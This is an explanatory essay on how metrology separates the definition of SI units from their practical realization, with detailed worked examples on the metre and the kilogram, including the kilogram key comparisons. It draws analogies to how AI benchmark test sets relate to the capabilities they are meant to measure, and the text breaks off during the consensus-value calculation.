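# The definition of a unit and its practical realization: how metrology separates them, and whether AI evaluation should

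## From a definition to a usable measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, separates the *definition* of a unit from its *realization*. The definition states what the unit is. Realizing the unit means producing an actual length, mass or voltage in a laboratory and establishing its value in that unit.

People who test AI may need a similar separation. They usually report an AI system's ability as a score on a fixed set of questions, and it is often unclear whether the questions sample that ability or define it. Metrologists have dealt with a version of this problem for more than a century and have their own vocabulary for the solution.

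These units belong to the SI, the modern metric system. Delegates from the member states of the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty, decide on the definitions at the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which generally meets every four years. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) runs comparisons between national laboratories and publishes the reference texts.

### When the kilogram was an object

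Until 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a single cylinder of platinum-iridium alloy, the international prototype, which BIPM keeps at Sèvres. The cylinder was both the definition and its only perfect realization, so the two could not be separated. Without a safeguard, if the cylinder had picked up 50 micrograms of dirt, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram by definition, and the mass of every other object, expressed in kilograms, would have fallen slightly. The definition therefore included a laboratory procedure. According to BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), the current guide to realizing the unit, the old definition referred to the prototype's mass immediately after a prescribed cleaning.

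BIPM's *The International System of Units* (2019), which metrologists call the SI Brochure, makes the official case for separating a unit's definition from its realization. It grants that an artefact, a manufactured object that serves as the unit, is "simple and clear", but artefacts can be lost, damaged or changed. Once the definition no longer refers to an object, a laboratory can in principle realize the unit independently, at any place and time. Metrologists can also adopt better ways of realizing the unit without changing its definition. The brochure's chief example is the metre, whose definition passed from metal bars to an atomic transition and then to the speed of light.

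How can a definition do without an object? Any measured value is a number times a unit, so the speed of light is

c = 299 792 458 × (1 metre per second).

Physicists take the speed of light to be the same always and everywhere. If the General Conference fixes its value at 299 792 458 metres per second, and the second is already defined, then a metre has to be the distance light covers in 1/299 792 458 of a second. The kilogram is defined in the same way from Planck's constant, which links the energy of a quantum of light to its frequency. The constant's fixed value is 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. Since the metre and the second are already defined, this value determines the kilogram.

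Before the 2019 redefinition, the cylinder had a mass of exactly one kilogram, and experimenters measured Planck's constant with some uncertainty. Now the constant is exact and the cylinder's mass has to be measured. Just after the change its mass was still 1 kg, but with a relative uncertainty of 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, or ten micrograms. BIPM still stores the cylinder under the old conditions because metrologists can now investigate whether its mass drifts, which was impossible by definition when the cylinder defined the kilogram.

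### Instructions kept outside the definition

A definition by constants contains no instructions. The kilogram's definition, for example, gives a number for Planck's constant but doesn't describe what to build. The instructions are in a separate document for each unit, the *mise en pratique* (French for "putting into practice"). The Consultative Committees write these documents. They are ten specialist bodies that each cover a field such as length, mass or thermometry, and their members are mostly metrology institutes.

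BIPM publishes these documents on its website as an appendix to the SI Brochure, so that the committees can revise them more often than a printed book would allow. All seven base units have one. The current version for the metre dates from 2026, the mole's from 2025, the kilogram's and the candela's from 2021, and those for the ampere, the kelvin and the second from 2019.

The argument from printing is somewhat weaker now that the Brochure is also a digital document, which BIPM revised in June 2026. The two kinds of text still differ in who may change them. A new definition requires a resolution of the General Conference, which is made up of delegates from the member states, while specialists can agree on a new mise en pratique through ordinary committee work, for example to include a better laser or balance.

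The kilogram document opens with the official meaning of *realize a unit*, which is to establish the value and uncertainty of a quantity of the same kind as the unit, consistently with the unit's definition. The object's mass can therefore differ from one kilogram. A lump of steel of 1.000 37 kg would do, provided that a laboratory has worked out that figure from the definition and can state its uncertainty.

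The committee's list of methods is open as well. In principle any method will do that can derive a mass from the defining constants. The committee names those that are easiest to carry out or that give the smallest uncertainties, at present a special electromechanical balance and a way of counting the atoms in a silicon crystal. It recognizes these as *primary methods*, and BIPM attaches four conditions to that title:

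- The method has the highest metrological properties, which roughly means that nothing more accurate is available.
- Metrologists can describe and understand its operation completely.
- They can write down a complete statement of its uncertainty in SI units.
- It needs no reference standard of the same quantity.

The SI Brochure treats independence from other standards as the essential feature of a primary method. Weighing an object against another of known mass lacks this independence, because someone must first have determined the known mass. A primary method ends this chain of comparisons by determining a mass without relying on any other mass.

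### Down the chain to the user

Most laboratories have no equipment of this kind, so they rely on a realization made elsewhere. OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) defines the terms for how that realization reaches them. OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, is one of eight bodies that maintain the Vocabulary through a joint committee, the JCGM. The 2012 text is the third edition. In January 2026 the committee agreed to put a fourth to a vote, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). The ballot on the draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), ran from 21 April to 14 July.

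In the 2012 edition, a *measurement standard* is a realization of the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and uncertainty, that serves as a reference. In comments published by BIPM, the chemists' union IUPAC objected to the "almost arcane idea" of realizing a definition and suggested plainer wording, but the drafters declined. IUPAC had a point, because OIML's text uses "realization" for three different procedures. In the strict sense, it means producing the unit from its definition. It also covers "reproduction", in which a laboratory bases a highly repeatable standard on a physical effect without going back to the definition, and the adoption of an object as the standard, as with the old kilogram. BIPM's phrase about realizing a unit corresponds to the strict sense.

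A value passes from the definition to the user in stages. A national laboratory uses a primary method to assign a value to a stable object, such as a one-kilogram sphere, which then becomes a *primary standard*. The sphere is too valuable for everyday use, so the laboratory compares other objects with it, and one of these may go to another laboratory as a *transfer standard*. (The Vocabulary divides this role between a travelling standard, built for transport, and a transfer device, an intermediary for comparing standards.) The second laboratory uses it to assign values to its own *working standards*, the weights that technicians routinely use to calibrate instruments, such as a pharmacist's or factory inspector's balance.

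Each handover to an instrument is a *calibration*, in which a technician records what the instrument indicates for standards of known value, then uses the relation between the two to convert later indications into results. A result has *traceability* when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each adding to the uncertainty, connects it to a reference. An article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine calls this arrangement a "principle of delegation". According to a note in OIML's entry on traceability, a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain mistakes.

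Uncertainty can only grow on the way down. Metrologists usually state it as a *standard uncertainty*, which is a standard deviation: with a bell-shaped spread, about two results in three fall within one standard uncertainty of the true value. Independent errors partly cancel, so their standard uncertainties do not simply add up. Their squares do:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

This is addition in quadrature. In the following invented chain for a one-kilogram weight, all figures are in micrograms.

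| Step | Uncertainty from this step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| A primary method gives the primary standard its value | 20 | 20 |
| Comparison of the transfer standard with the primary standard | 15 | 25 |
| Comparison of the working standard with the transfer standard | 60 | 65 |
| The user's own weighing | 156 | 169 |

Adding the uncertainties directly would have given 251 instead of 169. Because they are squared before they are added, the largest one dominates. If the national laboratory's primary standard had no uncertainty, the user's figure would drop only from 169 to 168. Improvements at the top of the calibration chain therefore make almost no difference to a pharmacist, though they matter a great deal to the few laboratories near the top.

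The formula holds only for independent errors. If every laboratory in the chain makes the same mistake about, say, the buoyancy of air, the true combined uncertainty moves towards the plain sum of the individual uncertainties. Metrologists then have to include covariances, which are extra terms for errors that vary together.

Even the meaning of "uncertainty" is still under discussion. A proposal for the fourth edition defined it as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", where the measurand is the quantity one sets out to measure. About 900 people attended a webinar on this in July 2025. Of the 450 or so who gave an opinion, two thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. In the end, JCGM's drafters kept the older, mathematical definition.

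### Checking one realization against another

Laboratories compare their primary standards with others that were realized independently, because they cannot compare a standard directly with the definition, which is a sentence with a number in it. An organized comparison of this kind is called a *key comparison*. BIPM runs one for the kilogram among laboratories that have a primary method. It compares their primary standards with each other and with its own stable weights, which preserve the reference values from earlier rounds. The results go into a database, and laboratories can use them to support the accuracy they claim for their calibrations.

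Under the rule in OIML's text, two results agree, or are compatible, if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference. If two laboratories have standard uncertainties of 20 and 15 micrograms, the difference between their results has a standard uncertainty of 25 micrograms, again by quadrature. With a multiple of two, a difference of 30 micrograms is unremarkable, but one of 90 micrograms points to a fault. One laboratory may have understated its uncertainty, or the object may have changed between the two measurements.

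Key comparisons cannot reveal an error that all the laboratories share, because their results will still agree. Agreement between two methods that rest on different physics is therefore better evidence that a result is correct than agreement between two copies of the same apparatus.

### When the description is too loose

All of this assumes that everybody is measuring the same thing. BIPM uses the length of a steel rod to show how that assumption can fail. "The length of this rod" describes the measurand well enough for rough work, but not for more accurate work, because steel expands as it warms. A one-metre rod grows by about 12 micrometres per degree Celsius, so if the description omits the temperature and the rod may be anywhere between 18 and 22 degrees, "its length" covers a range of nearly 50 micrometres. Narrowing that range requires a description that specifies the temperature,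 however good the instrument is.

Metrologists use the term *definitional uncertainty* for the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the description of the measurand. No measurement of the measurand, as described, can have a smaller uncertainty than this. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the vocabulary's third edition, recommends that chemists think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the beginning of the publication.

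### The question for AI tests

Metrologists have begun to take an interest in AI. JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on the subject in November 2025. The workshop concluded, among other things, that the two fields need a shared terminology and that metrological principles are useful for assuring the quality of AI data and results. These conclusions are still far from a mise en pratique for mathematical reasoning.

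An AI benchmark consists of a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called the *test set*, and rules for scoring the answers. A score on a thousand school mathematics problems is interesting mainly for what it suggests about all similar problems, the *task population*, or about some capability that the problems require. On the face of it, the population or capability corresponds to the definition of a unit, and the test set corresponds to one realization of it.

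But if nobody has described the population separately from the questions, the test set is both the definition and its realization, as the cylinder at Sèvres was for the kilogram. A description as loose as "mathematical ability" is incomplete in the same way as a rod's length given without a temperature. Some quantities may never be separable from their tests. The Rockwell hardness of a metal, for example, is defined only by the result of a prescribed procedure.

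A test set may relate to an AI capability as a realization relates to a unit. If so, two teams working from the same written description should be able to build separate test sets, and any one AI system's scores on the two should agree within their stated uncertainties.

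## The metre: one definition, several ways to realize it

The General Conference has defined the metre through the speed of light since 1983, when it gave up a definition based on the light of a krypton lamp. In 2018 it reworded the definition, which now states the fixed value of that speed outright and takes the second from the caesium atom. The length of the metre did not change. Either wording leads to the same equation:

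l = c · Δt

Here l is a length, c is the speed of light and Δt is the time light takes to travel that length in vacuum. Since c is exact, a laboratory only has to find Δt.

In 1983 the Conference also asked the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises BIPM, to draw up separate instructions for realizing the definition in practice, according to CIPM's *Revision of the practical realization of the definition of the metre* (2002). In BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the metre in the SI* (2019), the instructions fill 22 pages. The definition takes up a few lines, and most of the rest is about air, mirrors, lasers and crystals. Castelazo and Panfilo, in *Consultative Committee for Length*, list the improvements as a new method that uses silicon and an explicit description of two techniques that use light. BIPM issued another version in 2026, along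 with a new edition of its guide to x-ray measurements with silicon.

*The new mise en pratique for the metre* (Schodel, Yacoot and Lewis, 2021) notes that the methods in the 2019 text cover lengths from 10⁻¹¹ to 10¹³ metres, or from less than the size of an atom to well beyond the orbit of Neptune. No single apparatus comes close to covering that range.

### Timing a pulse

The most literal way to apply the equation is to time a flash of light. The apparatus splits a laser pulse in two. One half goes to a nearby mirror and back to a detector, which starts the clock. The other half goes to a mirror at the far end of the length in question and back to the same detector, which stops the clock. If the short path is negligible, the second pulse has covered the length twice, so

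l = ½ · c · Δt

This works very well for the distance to the Moon, where several missions have left reflectors. The pulse takes about two and a half seconds to return. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres in 384 000 kilometres, or four parts in ten billion. Almost all of the path is in vacuum, so BIPM puts the relative error below 10⁻⁸, or less than four metres, even if observers ignore the atmosphere.

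The same nanosecond error would ruin a measurement over a short distance. Light covers a millimetre in about 3.3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and BIPM's rule of thumb is that measuring one metre to within a millimetre requires timing accurate to about 3 picoseconds. Timing the light over a return trip relaxes this to nearly 7 picoseconds, which is still very demanding for electronics. The result would also be crude, since a tape measure can measure a metre just as accurately.

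Surveyors do use the method over long distances on the ground, where they have to correct for air. Air slows light by about 3 parts in 10 000, which would cause an error of 0.3 millimetres per metre if ignored. The correction is slightly larger for a pulse than for a continuous wave. A pulse contains waves of different wavelengths, which air slows by different amounts, so the pulse as a whole travels a little more slowly than the crests inside it. For green light, using the wrong speed causes an error of about 10 micrometres per metre. The definition concerns light in vacuum, so it doesn't provide these corrections.

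### Counting waves

For lengths up to a few metres, and for the most accurate work, laboratories use an interferometer. The layout is almost the same, but the laser shines continuously and the detector measures brightness instead of arrival times.

When the two returning beams meet crest on crest, they reinforce each other and the detector registers bright light. When crest meets trough, they weaken each other. Suppose the far mirror now moves away by half a wavelength. The light travels there and back, so its path grows by a whole wavelength. The beams are in step again, and the brightness has gone through one full cycle. An operator who slides the mirror along a length and counts N cycles therefore has

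l = N · λ/2

where λ is the wavelength. N need not be a whole number, since the brightness also shows what fraction of a cycle has passed.

This measurement still depends on time, because a wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency f. In vacuum, the formula is therefore the same as l = ½ · c · (N/f), where N/f is the extra time the light spends travelling. One cycle of red light at 633 nanometres lasts about two femtoseconds, less than a thousandth of the 3 picoseconds above. BIPM therefore classes interferometry as an indirect measurement of light's travel time and accepts it as a primary method alongside the direct one.

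### Where the frequency comes from

To turn a count into a length, the laboratory has to know its laser's frequency, f. It can measure f against an atomic clock, but many national laboratories look it up instead. The CIPM keeps a list of recommended frequencies, each for a particular transition in an atom, ion or molecule, with an uncertainty and operating conditions. The usual choice is a helium–neon laser locked to an absorption line of iodine vapour at 633 nanometres. Iodine molecules are the same everywhere, so a laboratory that follows the specification knows its laser's wavelength to within a few parts in 10¹¹, according to BIPM's *Realization of the SI metre using silicon lattice parameter and x-ray interferometry* (2022).

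The CIPM revises the list as measurements improve. BIPM's record of decisions includes updates in 2009, 2013 and 2015, all under the 1983 definition.

The list can also be wrong. According to BIPM's *Report of the 19th meeting* (2024), the minutes of the Consultative Committee for Length, one entry gave faulty operating conditions for an acetylene-stabilized laser. The committee had decided on the matter in 2007, but nobody turned the decision into a recommendation to the CIPM. The mistake surfaced when specialists were testing a digital version of the list, and the committee recommended a correction in 2024. Such an error can mislead a laboratory that relies on the entry, but it does not change the definition of the metre.

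Even with a correct list, a laboratory may build its laser badly. BIPM therefore requires laboratories that realize the metre with a listed source to take part in a key comparison, CCL-K11, at least every ten years, except for the "node" laboratories that serve as its hubs. *The CCL-K11 ongoing key comparison. Final report for 2022* (Matus, Wallerand and colleagues, 2024) describes that year's comparison of 633-nanometre lasers from two national institutes.

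CCL-K11 tests only the frequency of the light. A laboratory could pass it and still measure lengths poorly, so the institutes run separate comparisons with gauge blocks and other objects.

### A gauge block, from the laser to the workshop

Factories mostly get the metre from gauge blocks, which are small steel or ceramic bars with two flat, parallel faces a known distance apart. A national laboratory measures a block with an interferometer, and the block then serves as a transfer standard. A calibration company mechanically compares its own blocks with this standard, then uses them to check its customers' micrometers.

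To measure a steel block that should be 100 millimetres long, the operator presses it onto a flat plate so closely that the surfaces cling together, then puts both into the interferometer. Some of the light reflects from the top of the block and some from the plate around it, and the two paths differ by twice the block's length.

BIPM gives 632.9908 nanometres as the vacuum wavelength of an ordinary helium–neon laser. Half of that is 316.4954 nanometres, so a block of exactly 100 millimetres would span 315 960.36 half-wavelengths in vacuum. The interferometer shows only the fraction, here 0.36, so the operator has to find the whole number another way. A rougher measurement of the block's length is enough if it is accurate to about a tenth of a micrometre. Otherwise the operator repeats the observation with light of other colours, because only one plausible length will fit all the fractions.

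The next step is to correct for air, which has a refractive index of about 1.000 27 at 20 °C and normal pressure. Air shortens the waves by that factor, so the same block spans 316 045.67 half-wavelengths, 85 more than in vacuum. An operator who forgot this correction would overstate the block's length by 27 micrometres. Over a metre, the error would be 0.27 millimetres. Laboratories therefore either calculate the refractive index from the air's pressure, temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide content, or measure it by comparing a path through air with one through an evacuated cell.

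Then there is the steel. By an international standard, ISO 1, the dimensions of engineered parts refer to a temperature of 20 °C. BIPM uses an expansion of 10.7 millionths per degree for steel. If the block is at 20.1 °C and the operator believes it is at 20.0 °C, the error is

100 mm × 10.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 0.000 107 mm

or 107 nanometres. That is a third of a brightness cycle, which the interferometer shows easily, but the operator can't tell it apart from a longer block.

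The table applies BIPM's figures to this block. The assumed uncertainties in the middle column are invented, except those for the laser and the reflection.

| Source of uncertainty | Assumed standard uncertainty | Effect on the length, in nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a commercial stabilized laser | 1 part in 10⁹ | 0.1 |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 100 parts per million | 1.4 |
| Reflection from different steels | 3 nanometres | 3 |
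| Relative humidity | 10 percentage points | 9 |
| Air temperature | 0.1 °C | 9 |
| Air pressure | 100 pascals | 27 |
| Temperature of the block | 0.1 °C | 107 |

The entry for reflection accounts for the phase shift of reflected light, which depends on the material. The resulting difference in length is about 20 nanometres between steel and glass, which the operator can correct for, and about 3 nanometres between one steel and another.

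The seven effects add in quadrature to 111 nanometres. A perfect laser would leave that total at 111, whereas perfect knowledge of the block's temperature would reduce it to 30. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore enters after the definition and the frequency list have been applied. This holds only with a decent laser. For one that is neither stabilized nor calibrated, BIPM allows an uncertainty of 1.5 parts per million, which is 150 nanometres on this block and more than all the other effects combined.

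The sum also applies only if the air and the steel have separate thermometers. If one thermometer measures both and reads 0.1 °C too high, the two errors partly cancel, leaving an error of 98 nanometres.

Even "20 °C" needed clarifying, because thermometers in practice follow an agreed scale, ITS-90, which differs slightly from thermodynamic temperature. The length committee's experts on thermal expansion had trouble with this difference until a revision of ISO 1 specified ITS-90.

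Because the block matters so much, metrologists also disagree about how a laboratory should state its own ability. General guidance for national institutes recommends leaving out the uncertainty from the client's object and basing the claim on the best object available. For gauge blocks, that typically means one made of a material that hardly expands when heated. According to BIPM, Eves, of Canada's National Research Council, warned at the 2024 meeting that institutes might then circulate only such blocks and stop measuring temperature. A good result with such a block is weak evidence of how well a laboratory would measure one made of ordinary steel.

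### Lengths smaller than a wave

Different errors matter on a computer chip, where a line may be 50 nanometres wide, about a sixth of a half-wavelength of red light. Over such a short distance, errors from the air and the laser's wavelength hardly matter, and the difficulty is dividing a single cycle of brightness into hundreds or thousands of parts. Stray reflections and imperfect polarization distort the cycle, in most cases by about 0.1 nanometres, however well the laboratory knows the laser's frequency. Shorter waves would help, but BIPM notes that the shortest wavelength on the CIPM list in 2022 was 237 nanometres, more than a third of the wavelength of the usual red light.

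A silicon crystal offers a scale about 1650 times finer than the half-wavelength of the red laser. Its atoms lie in regular planes, and the spacing of one set of these planes is 192.015 571 4 picometres at 22.5 °C in vacuum, with a relative standard uncertainty of 1.67 × 10⁻⁸.

To measure length with the lattice spacing of silicon, technicians build an x-ray interferometer. They cut three thin slices into a single block of silicon, so that their atomic planes line up, and send x-rays through all three. Each time the third slice moves sideways by one plane spacing, the intensity of the emerging x-rays goes through one full cycle, so technicians can measure the movement by counting cycles. The wavelength of the x-rays doesn't affect the result. Mirrors on the interferometer let the technicians calibrate another instrument against the movement. BIPM considers an uncertainty of 10 picometres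 realistic over a distance of 10 micrometres. The uncertainty of the lattice spacing accounts for less than 0.2 picometres of that.

BIPM classes silicon as a *secondary* realization of the metre because it depends on an earlier measurement of length. Physicists first had to measure the crystal's lattice spacing in optical wavelengths. According to *The Measurement of the Silicon Lattice Parameter and the Count of Atoms* (Massa, Sasso and Mana, 2020), this step also made it possible to count atoms.

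A silicon crystal is a physical object, as the metal bar was, but no particular crystal has a special status. For work at the nanometre scale, BIPM (2022) regards the lattice spacing of silicon as a natural constant. The published value, however, assumes an ideal crystal. In BIPM's example of a high-purity crystal, carbon impurities alone shrink the spacing by a fraction of 1.75 × 10⁻⁸, slightly more than the stated uncertainty of the published value, so for the most accurate work a laboratory has to know what its silicon contains.

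The length committee approved the silicon route in 2018, partly because it feared that industry and science would otherwise turn to scales with no link to the SI. The route did not require a new definition of the metre, but the chair of the committee's nanometre working group later called the approval one of the committee's biggest changes since 1983.

Two realizations of the same quantity should agree where their ranges meet. The British, German and Italian metrology institutes built an instrument that joins the optical and x-ray ranges by combining the two kinds of interferometer. The optical part measures movements of up to a millimetre in either direction, and the x-ray part supplies the fine divisions, like the vernier scale on calipers. The same need for agreement arises when AI testers put tasks that take seconds and tasks that take hours on one scale.

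Silicon can also serve as a ruler in electron microscope images. Some electron microscopes resolve the planes of atoms, so an analyst can measure the width of a silicon line by counting the planes across it, about 260 for a line of 50 nanometres. Deciding where the line ends is the hard part, because silicon grows a layer of oxide and the boundary is ambiguous. For lines narrower than 200 nanometres, BIPM puts the achievable uncertainty below 1 nanometre, at twice the standard uncertainty. In one project to produce such lines as standards, transferring the value from the microscope to the intact samples had an uncertainty of up to 0.6 nanometres on the same basis, and the standards that reached users had an uncertainty of 1.5 to 2 nanometres.

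Specialists in chip dimensions generally accepted this use of the microscope. Surface chemists were more doubtful, partly because of their experience in two international comparisons of the thickness of oxide films on silicon. BIPM points out that the two groups were measuring different things. The line standards carried position markers, so different instruments could find the same spot on the same structure. For the films, "thickness" meant the amount of oxide on a wafer, and the samples in the first comparison had no markers, so the laboratories may have measured regions that didn't overlap or that differed in size.

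## The kilogram: what is done when realizations disagree

The kilogram's definition fixes the value of Planck's constant, h, but does not specify how to determine an object's mass from it. One primary method weighs the object against an electromagnetic force. The other counts the atoms in a silicon sphere and has to account for the oxide that grows on it. Any institute that masters either method could in principle issue its own kilogram. So far the institutes have agreed not to, because their results differed by more than their stated uncertainties could explain.

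### Weighing against a current

A Kibble balance, named after Bryan Kibble, who conceived it, holds up an object with a coil of wire in the field of a magnet. It works in two modes. In the weighing mode, the operator adjusts the current I in the coil until the magnetic force balances the object's weight:

m g = I B l

Here m is the unknown mass, g the local acceleration of gravity, B the strength of the field and l the length of wire in it. Nobody can measure B and l well enough for this purpose, so the operator gets rid of them. In the moving mode, the same coil travels through the same field at a speed v, which induces a voltage U:

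U = v B l

Dividing the first equation by the second removes B l and leaves

m g v = I U

The left side is mechanical power and the right side is electrical power. Suppose a one-kilogram object needs a current of 10 milliamperes and the coil moves at 2 millimetres per second. The voltage is then about 2 volts, and each side is about 0.02 watts. No machine delivers this power, because the current and the voltage are measured in different modes.

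Planck's constant comes in through the electrical measurements. The operator works out the current from the voltage across a resistor, so I U amounts to a voltage squared divided by a resistance. Two quantum effects tie voltages to h/2e and resistances to h/e², where e is the charge of the electron. In the combination e cancels and a single h remains:

m = h · b f² / (4 g v)

The frequency f and the pure number b come from the electrical measurements. Apart from h, the right side contains only lengths, times and pure numbers, so the balance yields a mass without reference to any other mass.

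A Kibble balance needs a very accurate value for gravity. Gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million per metre of height, so a three-centimetre error in the object's height would make the measured mass of a kilogram wrong by about 10 micrograms. BIPM has its own Kibble balance, and according to its *Annual Review 2025*, a new quantum gravimeter confirmed the value of g used there.

### Counting atoms

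The other route is the x-ray crystal density method. A silicon crystal repeats the same small cube over and over, and each cube accounts for eight atoms. If a is the length of the cube's edge, a sphere of volume V contains

N = 8V / a³

atoms. For a one-kilogram sphere, which is about 94 millimetres across, N is roughly 2.15 × 10²⁵. The sphere's mass is N times the mass of one atom. Physicists have measured the ratio of that atom's mass to Planck's constant very accurately, and since h is now exact, the ratio gives the atom's mass in kilograms.

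The sphere consists almost entirely of the isotope silicon-28, because natural silicon contains atoms of three different masses. Its volume grows with the cube of its diameter, so an error of only one nanometre in the mean diameter changes the calculated mass by about 32 micrograms. The laboratory also has to correct for impurities and missing atoms in the crystal, and add roughly 90 micrograms for the surface layers, which are mainly oxide.

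The Kibble balance and the silicon sphere share few sources of error. A tilted coil or an incorrect value for gravity can make the balance's result wrong, while the sphere's result can be wrong because its diameter or surface was measured incorrectly. Agreement between the two methods would therefore be strong evidence that both results are correct.

### Eight results that did not fit together

In 2017, specialists choosing a value for Planck's constant had eight measurements of it. Some of these differed by as much as four standard uncertainties (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). The redefinition went ahead and fixed the constant, so the disagreement now appears in realizations of the kilogram. An apparatus that gave too high a value for Planck's constant when starting from a known mass will now give too low a mass when starting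 from the fixed constant.

If each institute had calibrated weights against its own realization of the kilogram, a weight could have received different values in Canada and in Germany. In 2017, the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM) therefore asked the institutes to base their calibrations on one agreed average, the *consensus value*, until the spread of their results became compatible with the stated uncertainties. CCM's *detailed note on the dissemination process after the redefinition of the kilogram* (2019) describes the consensus value as an "ersatz realization experiment".

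The change is happening in phases. For the first 21 months after May 2019, calibrations were still based on the old prototype, whose mass now had an uncertainty of 10 micrograms. The first consensus value replaced it in February 2021. In a third phase, which has not begun, institutes will base calibrations on their own experiments.

### Three rounds of comparison

The average comes from a key comparison, CCM.M-K8, which BIPM has run three times. Participants in the first round needed a standard uncertainty below 200 micrograms and a peer-reviewed paper with a detailed uncertainty budget (Stock, 2021, *First CCM key comparison of kg realizations*).

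Each institute uses its own experiment to assign a mass to one or two 1 kg transfer standards, then sends them to Sèvres. BIPM weighs them against each other and against its own platinum-iridium cylinders, whose masses are still traceable to the old prototype. When the standards return, the institute checks whether their mass changed in transit.

Weighing one kilogram standard against another is much easier than realizing the unit. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2024 round, BIPM measured 468 mass differences and compared the transfer standards it weighed in vacuum with its reference cylinder, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 micrograms. The institutes' uncertainties in their realizations ranged from 12 to 54 micrograms, so BIPM's weighing barely obscured the differences between the experiments.

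One of the two transfer standards from NIM, the Chinese institute, gave a result 195 micrograms away from the other. NIM found no anomaly in its measurements, and the best guess was that the standard had changed after leaving the balance. NIM and BIPM agreed to leave it out. Of the 18 standards, 15 changed by no more than 10 micrograms.

Canada's NRC, with a Kibble balance, and Germany's PTB, with silicon spheres, mattered most because they claimed the smallest uncertainties. The table gives their results, with standard uncertainties (u), and the reference value for each round, which is an average of all eligible results weighted by 1/u². Values are in micrograms relative to BIPM's scale. A reference value of −18.8 means that the experiments, on average, gave a mass 18.8 micrograms lower than BIPM's cylinders gave for the same weight.

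| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kibble and joule balances | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Institutes using silicon spheres | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reference value | −18.8 ± 7.5 | −15.2 ± 7.4 | −10.7 ± 6.4 |
| NRC | −3.4 ± 11.8 | +3.8 ± 11.2 | +9.5 ± 11.8 |
| PTB | −39.9 ± 12.8 | −46.3 ± 14.2 | −18.5 ± 13.7 |
| Gap between NRC and PTB | 36.5 | 50.1 | 28.0 |
| Standard uncertainty of the gap | 17.4 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
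| Gap in standard uncertainties | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The first round compared Kibble balances from BIPM, South Korea (KRISS), the United States (NIST) and Canada, and silicon spheres from Japan (NMIJ) and Germany. It also included NIM's joule balance, a variant of the Kibble balance. In 2021, France (LNE), Switzerland (METAS) and Türkiye (UME) joined with Kibble balances, and KRISS dropped out. In 2024, CMS/ITRI from Taiwan added a third set of sphere measurements, which did not count towards the reference value because Taiwan is not a member state.

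The last two rows treat the NRC and PTB results as independent. If a gap of more than two standard uncertainties counts as disagreement, as is usual, the institutes disagreed in 2019 and 2021 and agreed in 2024. For a pair chosen in advance, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.8 standard uncertainties or more about once in 180 trials. This pair was not chosen in advance, and nine laboratories make 36 pairs, so a single gap of that size would be less remarkable. But NRC had been higher than PTB in 2019 too. Both institutes also differed from the 2021 reference value by more than the 95 per cent uncertainties given in BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2021*. NRC was 19.0 micrograms above it, with an uncertainty of 16.7 micrograms, and PTB was 31.1 micrograms below it, with an uncertainty of 24.3 micrograms.

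### Looking for the fault

A comparison can show that two laboratories disagree, but not which one is wrong. The definition can't settle the question either, because both laboratories followed it. In *To address lack of agreement between current realisations of the kilogram* (2023), the mass committee (CCM) asked the institutes to investigate their disagreements directly. Two AI test sets built from one description could also disagree without their makers being able to tell which is wrong.

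PTB reviewed every step of its realization and found a mistake in the surface analysis. It measures the oxide on a sphere by x-ray fluorescence. X-rays make the oxygen atoms emit radiation at a characteristic energy, and the intensity of that radiation gives the number of atoms. Scattered x-rays add a background that has to be subtracted, and PTB's software had been subtracting too much. The surface layers therefore came out about 14 micrograms too light, and a related correction to the sphere's volume added one more microgram. Stock and colleagues report that older data point to a similar error in PTB's 2019 and 2021 results.

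The correction explains only part of the improvement. It accounts for about 15 of the 28 micrograms by which PTB's result rose between 2021 and 2024. Simply adding 15 micrograms to the earlier PTB results shrinks the gap to NRC to about 1.2 standard uncertainties in 2019 and 1.9 in 2021. Two of PTB's transfer standards, a platinum-iridium cylinder and a silicon sphere, also keep giving results that differ by 14 to 24 micrograms, and a two-year search for the cause found no clear answer.

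A laboratory that looks for mistakes because its result is low will tend to find the ones that made it low, and may stop looking once it agrees with the others. An independent check is better evidence than agreement reached this way. PTB and NMIJ measured the same silicon sphere, and according to CCM's *Report of the 20th meeting* (2025), their measurements of its surface layer agreed very well, while their measurements of its volume differed by the equivalent of about 5 micrograms.

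This still leaves the crystal's lattice spacing unchecked, because both institutes take it from a single measurement at the Italian institute, INRIM. An error in that measurement would shift every silicon result in the same direction, and Stuart Davidson, who chairs the committee's working group on mass, called it a potential single point of failure. INRIM and PTB now plan to measure the spacing again with a new apparatus. CMS/ITRI is even less independent, because it measured only the surface layers of its sphere, with reference samples that PTB had calibrated, and took the other properties from PTB.

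Among the electrical realizations, NIST found sources of unexplained scatter in its Kibble balance and cut the total uncertainty from 27 to 13.5 micrograms. NRC's quantum resistance standard was broken in 2024, so the lab estimated its resistor's value from years of earlier calibrations. It then repaired the standard, repeated the whole realization in 2025 and combined the two results.

None of this work changed the definition. The committee could wait for PTB to correct its software without asking the General Conference to redefine the kilogram.

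### How the consensus value is set

After each round, the committee takes the plain average of the last three comparisons. For 2026 this was

(−18.8 − 15.2 − 10.7) / 3 = −14.9 micrograms

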